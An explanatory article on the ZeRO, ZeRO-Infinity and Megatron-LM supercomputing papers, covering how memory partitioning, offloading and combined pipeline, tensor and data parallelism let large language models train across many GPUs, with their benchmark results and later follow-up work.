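# ZeRO and Megatron-LM: the Supercomputing Conference papers on training very large language models

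## What problem were the three papers trying to solve?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by gradually adjusting numbers called parameters. By 2019, the largest models had billions of parameters. Developers train these models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. One GPU no longer had enough memory to train the largest models, and it would have taken too long to be useful, so developers had to spread each training run over many GPUs.

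Three papers from the supercomputing conference SC set out ways to do this. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gave each GPU a share of the data that GPUs training the same model had all been storing in full. Its sequel, *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021), moved much of the data off the GPUs, into the memory of the ordinary processors beside them and onto solid-state drives. Both papers came from Microsoft. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), from a group at Nvidia, Stanford University and Microsoft Research, instead combined three existing ways of dividing the work to keep thousands of GPUs busy.

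SC is short for the International Conference for High Performance Computing, Networking, Storage and Analysis, a yearly meeting that began in 1988. The papers fit there because they are mostly about moving numbers between processors without leaving the processors idle, which is what supercomputing researchers work on. SC21's *How to Submit* listed data and model parallelism among the topics it invited, alongside memory systems and communication between groups of processors. Deep learning had already borrowed some techniques from supercomputing. When the Chinese company Baidu released code for averaging results around a ring of GPUs, it described the method as borrowed from high-performance computing, in an account carried by insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017). Narayanan's group also ran its experiments on a supercomputer, Nvidia's Selene.

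The ZeRO team posted its preprint on 7 October 2019 and had revised it by May 2020. The SC20 programme entry for *ZeRO* (2020) lists the talk on 17 November 2020, at a conference held online because of the pandemic. The other two talks followed exactly a year later at SC21 in St. Louis, in the afternoon session *Large Scale Neural Network Training* (2021), with Megatron-LM at 1:30 and ZeRO-Infinity at 2:00. The Megatron-LM paper won the Best Student Paper award, which SC21 (2021) presented the next day. SC accepted about a quarter of submissions in both years. In 2021 it required authors to describe their code and data but made an evaluation of them optional, so a paper could be accepted without anyone rerunning its experiments.

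### What training keeps in memory

Training repeats the same three-part step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model computes predictions for a batch of text, layer by layer, and a formula turns the errors in those predictions into a single number, the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, in the update, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into changes) adjusts all the parameters.

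Running a finished model requires only its parameters and a forward pass. Training must also keep the gradients and whatever the optimizer stores between steps in memory. The parameters, gradients and optimizer data together are called the model states. Training also stores activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses.

The sizes depend on the recipe. The usual one for large models combined mixed precision with an optimizer called Adam. Mixed precision means 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, in the forward and backward passes, because GPUs multiply those faster, and 32-bit numbers, four bytes each, in the update, where 16-bit rounding would wipe out many small changes. Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance), and uses them to set a separate step size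 for each parameter. Writing Ψ for the number of parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues arrived at this count in the ZeRO paper:

- 2Ψ bytes for the 16-bit parameters
- 2Ψ bytes for the 16-bit gradients
- 12Ψ bytes for the optimizer, made up of a 32-bit copy of the parameters, the momentum and the variance at 4Ψ each

That makes 16Ψ bytes, eight times the size of the 16-bit parameters alone. GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, needs 3 gigabytes (GB) to store and 24 GB to train, not counting activations. The Nvidia V100 GPUs in Microsoft's experiments had 32 GB each. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes (TB), which would fill 500 of those GPUs and leave no room for activations.

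In the ZeRO-Infinity paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues give a different figure for the same recipe, 20 bytes per parameter, because they also count a 32-bit copy of the gradients. A trillion parameters then need 20 TB. The difference doesn't change any of the arguments, but it matters when comparing numbers between the papers. The count also depends on the optimizer. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used an optimizer called RMSProp in *GPipe*, a Google system, and needed 12 bytes per parameter.

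Activations grow with the batch as well as with the model. For a model built like GPT-2, the ZeRO paper estimates their number at about

12 × hidden dimension × batch size × sequence length × layers,

where the hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model. GPT-2 has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,600. A batch of 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, therefore produces about 30 billion activations, or 60 GB at two bytes each. That is more than double the model states, but developers already had a remedy in activation recomputation: keep only the input to each layer, discard the rest, and compute it again during the backward pass. By a formula in the ZeRO-Infinity paper, the saved inputs in this example take only about 5 GB, and the price is roughly a third more computation. No comparable trick shrank the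 model states, which the backward pass and the update need in full.

### Why more memory would not have been enough

Even with unlimited memory, a single GPU would take too long to train the largest models. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on one V100 GPU would take about 288 years. They point out that developers can get around the memory limit by swapping parameters between the GPU and its host computer, but training would still take that long.

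The two problems call for very different numbers of GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's model states take up 2.8 TB, which 88 V100s could just hold. Finishing 288 years of work in a month would take about 3,500 V100s, even if coordinating them took no time. Making the model fit in memory therefore solves only the smaller part of the problem for a developer who wants to train GPT-3 from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on specialised data, needs far less computation, so memory may well be the whole obstacle there.

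GPU memory was also growing more slowly than the models. The ZeRO-Infinity paper notes that the largest models had grown a thousandfold in three years, from about a hundred million parameters to more than a hundred billion, while the memory of a single GPU had grown from 16 to 80 GB.

### Three ways to divide the work

Take a toy model with four layers, a batch of 16 examples, and four GPUs.

Under **data parallelism**, every GPU holds all four layers and processes four of the examples. After the backward pass, the GPUs average their four different sets of gradients and each makes the same update, so the copies of the model stay identical. They do the averaging with an all-reduce, a group communication that combines the data from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the result. Nvidia's *Collective Operations*, part of the documentation for its communication library, explains that an all-reduce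 is equivalent to two simpler operations, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. If the toy model had just four parameters, the reduce-scatter would leave the first GPU with the summed gradient for the first parameter, the second GPU with the sum for the second, and so on. The all-gather would then copy all four sums to every GPU. In a model with Ψ parameters, each of these two operations moves about Ψ numbers per GPU, so data parallelism moves about 2Ψ numbers per GPU in each training step.

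Data parallelism shortens training but saves no memory on model states, because each GPU still holds the entire model. On 32 GB V100s, Rajbhandari and colleagues could train models of at most 1.4 billion parameters this way. The speedup is also limited, because each GPU needs at least one example per batch, so the number of GPUs can't exceed the batch size. Efficiency drops well before that point because each GPU has too little work.

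**Tensor parallelism** cuts up the matrices inside each layer. (The ZeRO papers call it "model parallelism".) Each of the four GPUs holds a quarter of every layer and processes all 16 examples. These language models use a design called the transformer. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Tensor parallelism cuts A into four blocks of columns and B into four blocks of rows. The first GPU can compute GeLU(XA₁)B₁ on its own, the second can compute GeLU(XA₂)B₂, and so on. The four results add up to exactly what the uncut matrices would have produced, and adding them takes an all-reduce. The other part of the layer, attention, divides in a similar way, so Narayanan and colleagues count two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

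The next computation cannot start until each of those all-reduces finishes, so tensor parallelism depends heavily on link speed. Microsoft's cluster used DGX-2 nodes, which are Nvidia servers with 16 GPUs each. A link inside a node carried 300 GB per second, compared with 12.5 GB per second for a link between nodes. Splitting the matrices across more GPUs also leaves each GPU with pieces too small to use it fully. In practice, tensor parallelism worked well inside one node but badly across several.

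**Pipeline parallelism** leaves the layers whole and places them on different GPUs. The first GPU runs the first layer and sends its activations to the second, which runs the second layer, and so on down the line. Little data has to travel: Huang and colleagues ran a transformer 3.3 times as fast on eight GPUs as on two, over slow connections. The difficulty is idleness. If the 16 examples go through together, only one GPU works at any moment. GPipe therefore splits the batch into microbatches, so that the first GPU can start on the second microbatch while the second GPU handles the first. With four microbatches the forward pass takes seven turns, and each GPU works for four of them and idles for three. In general, with K GPUs and M microbatches, the idle share is

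(K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

This idle time, called the pipeline bubble, is 3/7 of the total time here, or 43%. Sixteen microbatches of one example each would reduce it to 3/19, about 16%. Huang and colleagues found the loss almost negligible with at least four microbatches per accelerator, partly because an accelerator can do some of its activation recomputation while it waits. Reaching that ratio often requires a large batch, however, and Narayanan's group put the loss at up to half the time when there are too few microbatches. The Microsoft authors also objected that a developer has to rewrite the model to cut it into stages, and that a model with complicated connections between its layers may not divide into stages of equal work.

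### The starting point in 2019

Large models could already fit into a cluster. In 2018, Huang and colleagues fit a transformer with 83.9 billion parameters into 128 TPUs, Google's accelerators. That was a test of capacity, but the largest translation model they trained had 6 billion parameters.

The GPU result to beat came from the first Megatron-LM paper, which Nvidia researchers released in 2019. Readers can easily confuse it with the SC21 paper, which extends the same software. The 2019 paper introduced the tensor-parallel scheme described above and used it to train a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s. Each of 64 groups of eight GPUs split one copy of the model among its members and trained on a different share of the data. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take up 133 GB, or about 17 GB per GPU, which fits on a V100. The system ran at 15.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s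 is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second). That was 76% of what 512 GPUs would achieve if each worked as fast as a single GPU training a smaller model alone.

By the same arithmetic, the 16 GPUs of a DGX-2, with 512 GB between them, can hold the model states of 32 billion parameters and nothing else. Activations and other working data also need memory, so Rajbhandari and colleagues put the approach's practical limit at 16 to 20 billion. Newer hardware barely raised the limit. Narayanan and colleagues give about 20 billion for the later DGX A100, a node with eight 80 GB GPUs. That is one fiftieth of a trillion parameters, and any model above the limit had to send its all-reduces over the slow links between nodes.

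The 2019 Megatron-LM paper ended by suggesting a combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism for models above 16 billion parameters, and the SC21 paper implemented that idea. Microsoft's researchers instead tried to reduce the waste in data parallelism, where 64 groups of GPUs would each store a copy of the same model states.

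## How do ZeRO and ZeRO-Infinity fit larger models into memory?

ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate copies of the model states. This works because a GPU doesn't need all of the model states all of the time. It uses the optimizer's values only during the update, and a layer's parameters only while that layer is running. Each GPU can therefore store one share of the model states and get the rest from the other GPUs when it needs them.

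### The three stages of ZeRO

Rajbhandari and colleagues describe three stages, each of which splits more than the one before.

In stage 1, the GPUs split only the optimizer's values. With N GPUs, each one stores the 32-bit parameters, momentum and variance for 1/N of the model, and updates only that part. An all-gather then gives every GPU the complete set of new 16-bit parameters.

Stage 2 of ZeRO also splits the gradients across GPUs. With N GPUs, each one updates 1/N of the parameters and needs only the gradients for those parameters. As the backward pass produces each gradient, the GPUs sum their values for it on the GPU that will use it, and the others free the memory.

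Stage 3 of ZeRO also splits the 16-bit parameters across the GPUs, so no GPU ever holds the whole model. Just before a layer runs, the GPU that stores its parameters broadcasts them to the others, which delete them once the layer finishes.

The paper's example is a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs:

| | Bytes per GPU | Example | Numbers moved per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16Ψ | 120 GB | 2Ψ |
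| Stage 1 | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB | 2Ψ |
| Stage 2 | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB | 2Ψ |
| Stage 3 | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB | 3Ψ |

In stage 1, each GPU still holds all the 16-bit parameters and gradients, which take up 30 GB here, plus one 64th of the 90 GB of optimizer data. Adding GPUs doesn't shrink those 30 GB, so stage 1 can't reduce memory by more than a factor of four. For the same reason, stage 2 can't reduce it by more than a factor of eight. Stage 3 has no such limit, and the paper's claim about trillion-parameter models depends on it. Such a model needs 16 TB, which divided among 1,024 GPUs is about 16 GB each, half the memory of a V100.

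The last column follows from the two halves of an all-reduce, a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, which move Ψ numbers each. In stages 1 and 2, each GPU receives the summed gradients for its own share in the reduce-scatter, updates the matching parameters, and passes them on in the all-gather, so the total is still 2Ψ. In stage 3, the GPUs collect the parameters during the forward pass (Ψ), collect them again during the backward pass because they have deleted them since (Ψ), and reduce-scatter the gradients (Ψ), for a total of 3Ψ. They can skip the all-gather after the update because the next forward pass collects the new parameters. The first eightfold memory saving therefore requires no extra communication, but going beyond it with stage 3 requires 50% more.

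Google had already used the idea behind stage 1. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's entry to MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train models. With very few examples on each processor core, the Adam update took about 45% of each training step for a translation model. Google split the update across the cores, then used an all-gather to distribute the new parameters. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) calls this a key technique in that entry. Google did this to save time, while the ZeRO paper used it to save memory and extended it to gradients and parameters.

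ZeRO also reduces the memory used for things other than model states. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in a group normally saves the same layer inputs. ZeRO splits these inputs among the GPUs instead. For a 100-billion-parameter model, splitting them among 16 GPUs cuts the memory they take from about 33 GB per GPU to 2 GB, and adds less than 10% to the communication that tensor parallelism already needs. ZeRO can also move these inputs to CPU memory. It uses communication buffers of a fixed size, whereas earlier software used buffers that grew with the model and reached 12 GB at 3 billion parameters. Finally, it reserves contiguous blocks of memory in advance. Without them, some runs failed with over 30% of the memory still free, because the free space was split into pieces that were too small.

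### The tests on 400 GPUs

The ZeRO team tested the system on 400 V100 GPUs, using the September 2019 version of Megatron-LM as the baseline for large models. ZeRO ran models of up to 170 billion parameters. For models of 8 to 100 billion parameters, it averaged about 15,000 teraFLOP/s in total (a teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second), just over 30% of the hardware's peak, and ran up to ten times as fast as the baseline. In a separate test on 128 GPUs, it ran a 13-billion-parameter model without tensor parallelism at more than 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Ordinary data parallelism could only run models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, at less than half that speed.

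These results come from stages 1 and 2. The team had not yet built stage 3, so the trillion-parameter figure in the paper's title was a calculation. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* announced the open-source library containing ZeRO, which at first offered only stage 1, and reported a speedup of three to five times for models of 20 to 80 billion parameters.

The tenfold speedup depends heavily on how the baseline had to run. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, the ZeRO runs also used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism, but only within a node. The baseline relied on tensor parallelism alone to fit a model in memory. At 100 billion parameters, it split every layer across 128 GPUs in eight nodes, which sent the all-reduces inside each layer over the slow links between nodes. It also had so little memory left that its total batch was 6 examples, compared with 800 for ZeRO. At 170 billion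 parameters, the batches were 2 and 300.

This was a reasonable picture of what a Megatron-LM user could do in 2019, because the shortage of memory forced such a bad configuration. The comparison also used speed per GPU, so the baseline wasn't penalized for using slightly fewer GPUs. But the test can't show how much of the gain came from saving memory and how much from avoiding the slow links. It also didn't include pipeline parallelism, so it can't show how ZeRO compares with that method. Narayanan and colleagues later tested stage 3 against a combination that included pipeline parallelism.

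For a 60-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the total speed. The ZeRO paper attributes this to larger batches, which the memory savings made possible. Each copy of the model occupied 16 GPUs, so 64 GPUs held 4 copies and 400 GPUs held 25. By the stage 2 formula, with 3.75 billion parameters per GPU, the model states take up 20.6 GB on each GPU with 4 copies and 9.6 GB with 25. The extra 11 GB was used to raise the batch for each copy from 16 examples to 64, which gave the GPUs more computation for each piece of data they moved.

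ZeRO says this trend should continue beyond 400 GPUs, but by the same formula, adding more GPUs could free only about another 2 GB on each. The total batch had also grown from 64 examples to 1,600, and very large batches can slow down learning. ZeRO considers its batches still small enough to be safe, but the scaling test measured only speed.

### Moving the model states off the GPUs

ZeRO-Infinity adds offloading to stage 3, so each GPU's share of the model states can stay in CPU memory or on NVMe (fast solid-state) drives. A DGX-2 node had 0.5 TB of GPU memory, 1.5 TB of CPU memory and 28 TB of drives. Even at the ZeRO-Infinity paper's 20 bytes per parameter, the model states of a trillion-parameter model fit on one node's drives. The GPUs run the forward and backward passes, and the CPUs update the parameters, reading the optimizer's values from the drives in chunks.

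The difficulty is speed. A V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 GB per second, but it can read CPU memory or a drive at only about 12 GB per second, the limit of the PCIe link that connects it to the rest of the node. To work out how much this matters, Rajbhandari and colleagues use a simple formula:

efficiency = (intensity × bandwidth) / (intensity × bandwidth + peak)

Here the peak is the GPU's computing speed when it never waits for data. ZeRO-Infinity reports a measured peak of about 70 teraFLOP/s on a DGX-2, well below the V100's theoretical maximum. Intensity is the number of operations the GPU performs for each byte it moves.

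For parameters and gradients, the intensity comes out neatly. Each parameter takes part in eight operations per token: two in the forward pass, two when the GPU recomputes activations, and four in the backward pass. The GPU loads the parameter once for each of those three phases and sends out one gradient, which makes four two-byte numbers, or eight bytes. Eight operations per token divided by eight bytes leaves the number of tokens, so

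intensity = sequence length × batch size.

With a single sequence of 1,024 tokens per GPU and a bandwidth of 70 GB per second, intensity times bandwidth is 71.7 teraFLOP/s, so the efficiency is 71.7 / (71.7 + 70), or about 51%. At 12 GB per second, the product falls to 12.3 teraFLOP/s and the efficiency to 12.3 / (12.3 + 70), or about 15%.

The formula assumes that the GPU alternates between loading and computing. At 51%, the two take about equally long, so a system that does both at once could in theory do all the loading during computation. At 15%, loading takes almost six times as long as computing, so most of the loading time would remain even if the two overlapped. With a larger batch of 16 sequences per GPU, even 12 GB per second gives 74%. But 16 sequences on each of hundreds of GPUs add up to a very large total batch, and their activations need memory too.

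The optimizer's values are harder to offload. The system has to read and write 16 bytes for every parameter, which cuts the intensity to a quarter, and the update comes after the backward pass, so these transfers can't overlap with the forward and backward passes. ZeRO-Infinity estimates that 90% efficiency with two sequences per GPU takes nearly 1.5 TB per second. The cluster's nodes can supply this bandwidth together, since each updates its own share at the same time. Saved layer inputs need only 1 to 4 GB per second.

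ZeRO-Infinity gets past the 12 GB per second limit by using every GPU's link at once. In the original stage 3, one GPU stores all of a given layer's parameters. If those parameters were in CPU memory, that GPU would have to load them through its own link while the other links sat idle. ZeRO-Infinity instead splits each matrix into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each GPU loads its own piece, and an all-gather assembles the matrix over the much faster links between GPUs. With this method, one DGX-2 can load about 48 GB per second from CPU memory and 25 GB per second from the drives, and both rates grow with the number of nodes. In a test on 64 GPUs, the backward pass ran almost twice as fast as with ZeRO-Offload, an earlier Microsoft system that sent offloaded gradients through a single link.

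Prefetching hides much of the remaining delay. A parameter on a drive must go to CPU memory, then to a GPU, and then through the all-gather. ZeRO-Infinity records the order of the model's operations so that it can start these steps early. While the GPUs compute one operation, the system gathers the parameters for the next operation, copies those for the second one ahead from CPU memory, and reads those for the third from the drives. Prefetching sped up training a lot with small batches but only a little with large ones, where computation takes up most of the time.

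Some layers are too big for a GPU even one at a time. With a hidden dimension of 65,536, the largest matrix in a transformer layer and its gradients take up about 64 GB. ZeRO-Infinity splits such a matrix into tiles and runs them one after another on the same GPU, whereas tensor parallelism would run them at the same time on several GPUs. The ZeRO-Infinity paper tests this with the GPU's memory deliberately broken up into 2 GB chunks. The largest hidden dimension that worked was about 8,000 without tiling and about 64,000 with 16 tiles.

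### What ZeRO-Infinity achieved

On 512 V100s, ZeRO-Infinity could fit a model with 32 trillion parameters. The rival method, which combines data, tensor and pipeline parallelism and keeps everything in GPU memory, could fit only about 650 billion. The 32 trillion figure is plausible, since that many parameters at 20 bytes each need 640 TB, and the 32 nodes had almost 900 TB of drives. According to Microsoft's announcement of the system, *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*, this figure came from a measured run, while the larger sizes for bigger clusters are projections.

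At 500 billion parameters, where both methods fit in memory, they were almost equally fast. Beyond that, ZeRO-Infinity reached up to 49 teraFLOP/s per GPU, falling to 43 at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion. The paper gives no speed for 32 trillion. It attributes the drop to smaller batches. Even with the model states on drives, CPU memory could hold saved layer inputs for only 1.25 sequences per GPU at 20 trillion parameters, compared with 3 at 5 trillion.

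The paper presents ZeRO-Infinity as a way to avoid tensor parallelism, but its largest speed tests still used it. The runs at 5 and 10 trillion parameters split each layer across four GPUs, and the run at 20 trillion used eight. The evidence that tensor parallelism can be avoided comes from a single node, where ZeRO-Infinity ran models of up to a trillion parameters using only data parallelism. Up to 100 billion parameters, it exceeded 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which makes fine-tuning a model the size of GPT-3 on one node look practical. Training a trillion-parameter model on one node looks less practical, because each update has to read 16 TB of optimizer data and write it back, and the reading alone takes over ten minutes at 25 GB per second.

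### Where later researchers found the bottleneck

Recent measurements also found that this update was slow. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (*MLP-Offload*, SC25, 2025) timed DeepSpeed on a node with four of Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs. A step for a 20-billion-parameter model took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer's values in CPU memory, and 67 seconds with them on drives. For a 40-billion-parameter model using the drives, a step took 242 seconds, including 213 for the update. With the optimizer's values on drives, reading and writing took up 99% of the update time.

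This is consistent with the ZeRO-Infinity results, because the conditions here were much harsher. The drives in this node could write at most 5.3 GB per second, and the tests normally used one sequence per GPU at a time, while the ZeRO-Infinity tests used 24 or more for mid-sized models on one node. The comparison shows how much ZeRO-Infinity's good results depended on fast drives and large batches.

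Maurya and colleagues also found waste that software could fix. DeepSpeed processed the optimizer's values in the same order at every step, so the values still in CPU memory from the previous step were always the ones it needed last, and it overwrote them before reaching them. Their system reverses the order at every other step. It also stores some of the data on the cluster's shared file system, lets only one process use a drive at a time, and avoids writing 32-bit gradients to the drives. Together these changes made steps about 2.5 times as fast. *10Cache* (2025) similarly reports that ZeRO-Infinity fetches nearly all the optimizer's values from the drives and waits for each one. *10Cache* also gains speed by keeping some of these values in CPU memory.

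Another remedy is to do more computation per update by sending several microbatches through the model before each update. Yin and Qian (2025), in *GreedySnake*, point out that ZeRO-Infinity takes one microbatch through all the layers before starting the next, so it has to load the whole model again for every microbatch. GreedySnake takes all the microbatches through one layer before moving to the next. It then has to save and reload more activations, but these are much smaller than the parameters in a large model. For a 65-billion-parameter model, each extra microbatch added 16.4 seconds of computation and only 1.1 seconds of data transfer. On a single A100 GPU, GreedySnake ran about twice as fast as ZeRO-Infinity at 65 billion parameters and 2.5 times as fast at 175 billion.

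*An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of drives. Offloading everything possible to drives cut CPU memory use by 60 to 80% but reduced speed by 30 to 50%.

When the data fits in CPU memory, the drives no longer limit speed, but other delays do. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU with a 900 GB per second link. Ruwase also co-wrote both ZeRO papers, and the study applies the same efficiency formula. The older software ran slowly despite the fast link. With ZeRO-Offload, the GPU stood idle for 40 to 50% of each step, largely because it and the CPU waited for each other. ZeRO-Infinity stayed below 50 teraFLOP/s on a chip with a peak of 990, because it sent data in pieces too small to use the link well. SuperOffload sends larger pieces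 and lets the CPU begin the update before it has checked all the gradients, undoing the work in the rare cases where a check fails. It ran up to 2.5 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload. It was also up to 67% faster than ordinary data parallelism without offloading, partly because the GPU no longer had to do most of the update.

Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, go further and keep all the model states in CPU memory, sending layers to the GPU only while they are needed. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of CPU memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model took up 1.44 TB, nearly all of that memory. They conclude that CPU memory now limits model size on a single node. *SlideDP* (2026) describes a further problem when the node has several GPUs. The GPUs' exchanges with each other, their transfers to and from the CPU, and the CPU's updates can all compete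 for the same links and memory.

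## How does the Megatron-LM paper keep thousands of GPUs busy?

Offloading lets a few GPUs hold a very large model, but it doesn't make them compute faster. Narayanan and colleagues note that training such a model on so few GPUs could take thousands of years. They ask how a developer with thousands of GPUs and a fixed batch size should divide the work so that the GPUs wait as little as possible.

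PTD-P, the method in the Megatron-LM paper, combines pipeline, tensor and data parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs within a node, pipeline parallelism divides the layers into stages across nodes, and data parallelism copies the whole arrangement. With p pipeline stages, t GPUs sharing each layer and d copies of the model, the total is p × t × d GPUs.

The largest model, which had 1.008 trillion parameters in 128 layers, used 64 × 8 × 6 = 3,072 GPUs. Each node of eight A100s held two layers, so 64 nodes held the whole model, and six groups of 64 nodes worked on different examples. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take up about 31.5 GB per GPU, which fits easily in the A100's 80 GB.

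The placement follows from how much data each method moves. In the trillion-parameter model, a layer's output for one 2,048-token sequence is a table of 2,048 × 25,600 numbers, or about 105 MB at two bytes each. With tensor parallelism, each GPU moves seven times that, about 730 MB, per layer per sequence. A pipeline stage passes on only 105 MB per sequence in the forward pass and the same in the backward pass, however many layers it contains. Data parallelism needs only one all-reduce per training step.

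Tests on 64 GPUs supported this. A model with about 162 billion parameters trained fastest with t = 8, the number of GPUs in a node, and a bad mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. A 5.9-billion-parameter model trained more slowly as the team replaced data parallelism with tensor or pipeline parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues therefore advise using just enough tensor and pipeline parallelism to fit the model in memory, and data parallelism for the remaining GPUs.

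Microsoft had already announced in September 2020 that its DeepSpeed library could combine the same three methods, arranged in much the same way, and reported running a trillion-parameter model on 800 V100s at 47 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The Megatron-LM paper added a better pipeline schedule, a way to cut traffic between nodes, faster GPU code, and a fuller study of how the three methods affect each other.

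### Splitting the matrices

In the part of a transformer layer that computes GeLU(XA)B, tensor parallelism splits A by columns and B by rows, so the GPUs need only one all-reduce, after both multiplications.

If two GPUs split A by rows instead, each would compute only one term of the sum XA = X₁A₁ + X₂A₂. Because GeLU is nonlinear, the GPUs would need an extra all-reduce to add the terms before applying it.

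Splitting A by columns gives the first GPU the complete left half of XA, so it can apply GeLU immediately. In the next multiplication, those columns are multiplied only by the top half of B's rows, so the first GPU needs only that half of B and no data from the second GPU.

Attention splits even more naturally because its "heads" work independently until a final matrix multiplication mixes their results. The trillion-parameter model has 160 heads, so each of the eight GPUs takes 20 heads and the matching rows of the final matrix.

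### Shrinking the pipeline bubble

A pipeline has to empty at the end of every batch, or some microbatches would go forward through the old parameters and backward through the new ones. Some systems allow this and avoid most of the idle time, but Narayanan and colleagues wanted exactly the same updates as ordinary training, because outdated parameters can slow learning or make the final model less accurate.

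Suppose each stage takes time f for one microbatch's forward pass and time b for its backward pass. With m microbatches, a stage does m(f + b) of useful work. Filling the pipeline costs p − 1 forward passes of waiting and emptying it costs p − 1 backward passes, so the idle time is (p − 1)(f + b). Dividing idle time by useful time gives

bubble = (p − 1) / m.

GPipe's formula divides the idle time by the total time, so it gives lower values. Four GPUs with four microbatches have a bubble of 3/4 by the Megatron-LM paper's formula and 3/7 by GPipe's.

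In the trillion-parameter run, each of the six copies processes 512 of the batch's 3,072 sequences. If each microbatch is one sequence, m is 512 and the bubble is 63/512, or 12.3%.

The paper's main new idea, the interleaved schedule, reduces this by giving each GPU several small groups of layers instead of one large group. With 16 layers on four GPUs, the first GPU would normally hold layers 1 to 4. With two groups per GPU, it holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and every microbatch goes around the GPUs twice. Each visit takes half as long, so the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. In general, with v groups per GPU,

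bubble = (p − 1) / (v × m).

With v = 2, the trillion-parameter bubble falls to 6.2%. It can't fall much further this way, because each node has only two layers to divide. However, activations must cross between GPUs v times as often, and the number of microbatches must be a multiple of the number of stages.

The order of the passes also affects memory use. GPipe runs all the forward passes first, so a stage must keep activations for all 512 microbatches. Narayanan's group built on an earlier schedule in which each stage alternates forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. The bubble is the same size, but with 64 stages no GPU keeps activations for more than 64 microbatches. The interleaved version needs a similar amount of memory.

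According to the formula, microbatches should also be as small as possible, but GPUs multiply larger matrices more efficiently. On a single GPU, larger microbatches raised speed by up to 30%. For a 91-billion-parameter model with eight pipeline stages, two sequences per microbatch worked best. Activation recomputation slowed training of a 145-billion-parameter model by up to a third at small batch sizes, but it freed enough memory for larger batches. Training with these larger batches was up to twice as fast as the best run without recomputation, because the bubbles were smaller.

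Later schedules reduce idle time further. Amer, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*, describe one called Zero Bubble, which computes the gradients of a layer's inputs separately from those of its parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, explains that the backward pass through earlier layers needs the input gradients, but nothing needs the parameter gradients until the update. A GPU can therefore compute the parameter gradients when it would otherwise be idle. DualPipe, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also sends microbatches into the pipeline from both ends.

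### Using all the network cards

Interleaving was worthwhile only because the team also cut the traffic between nodes. After the last all-reduce in a layer, all eight GPUs in a node hold the same output. If each GPU sends that output to its counterpart in the next node, the same 105 MB crosses the network eight times.

Each node on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer has eight network cards for this traffic, so in PTD-P each GPU sends a different eighth of the output, about 13 MB, through its own card. The receiving GPUs then combine the pieces with an all-gather over the fast links inside their node. This made a GPT-3-sized model up to 11% faster on 96 GPUs. Without it, the interleaved schedule was slower than the ordinary one at large batch sizes, because the extra traffic took more time than the smaller bubble saved.

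### Results on Selene

Narayanan and colleagues tested ten models, adding GPUs as the models grew. Five of them show the pattern:

| Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Pipeline × tensor × data | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 32 | 1 × 1 × 32 | 137 | 44% |
| 18.4 | 256 | 1 × 8 × 32 | 135 | 43% |
| 145.6 | 1,536 | 8 × 8 × 24 | 148 | 47% |
| 529.6 | 2,520 | 35 × 8 × 9 | 163 | 52% |
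| 1,008 | 3,072 | 64 × 8 × 6 | 163 | 52% |

Training the largest model reached a total of 502 petaFLOP/s. Efficiency rose as the system grew, when it would normally fall, because larger models have larger matrices and the added communication was small in comparison. These speeds include the time spent loading data and updating the parameters.

Part of the speed came from GPU code that would help however the work was divided among the GPUs. A GPU computes simple operations such as GeLU quickly, but for each one it has to read the numbers from memory and write them back. The team fused several of these operations into one, so that the GPU reads and writes only once. This raised speed by 19% for the GPT-3-sized model and 11% for the 530-billion-parameter one.

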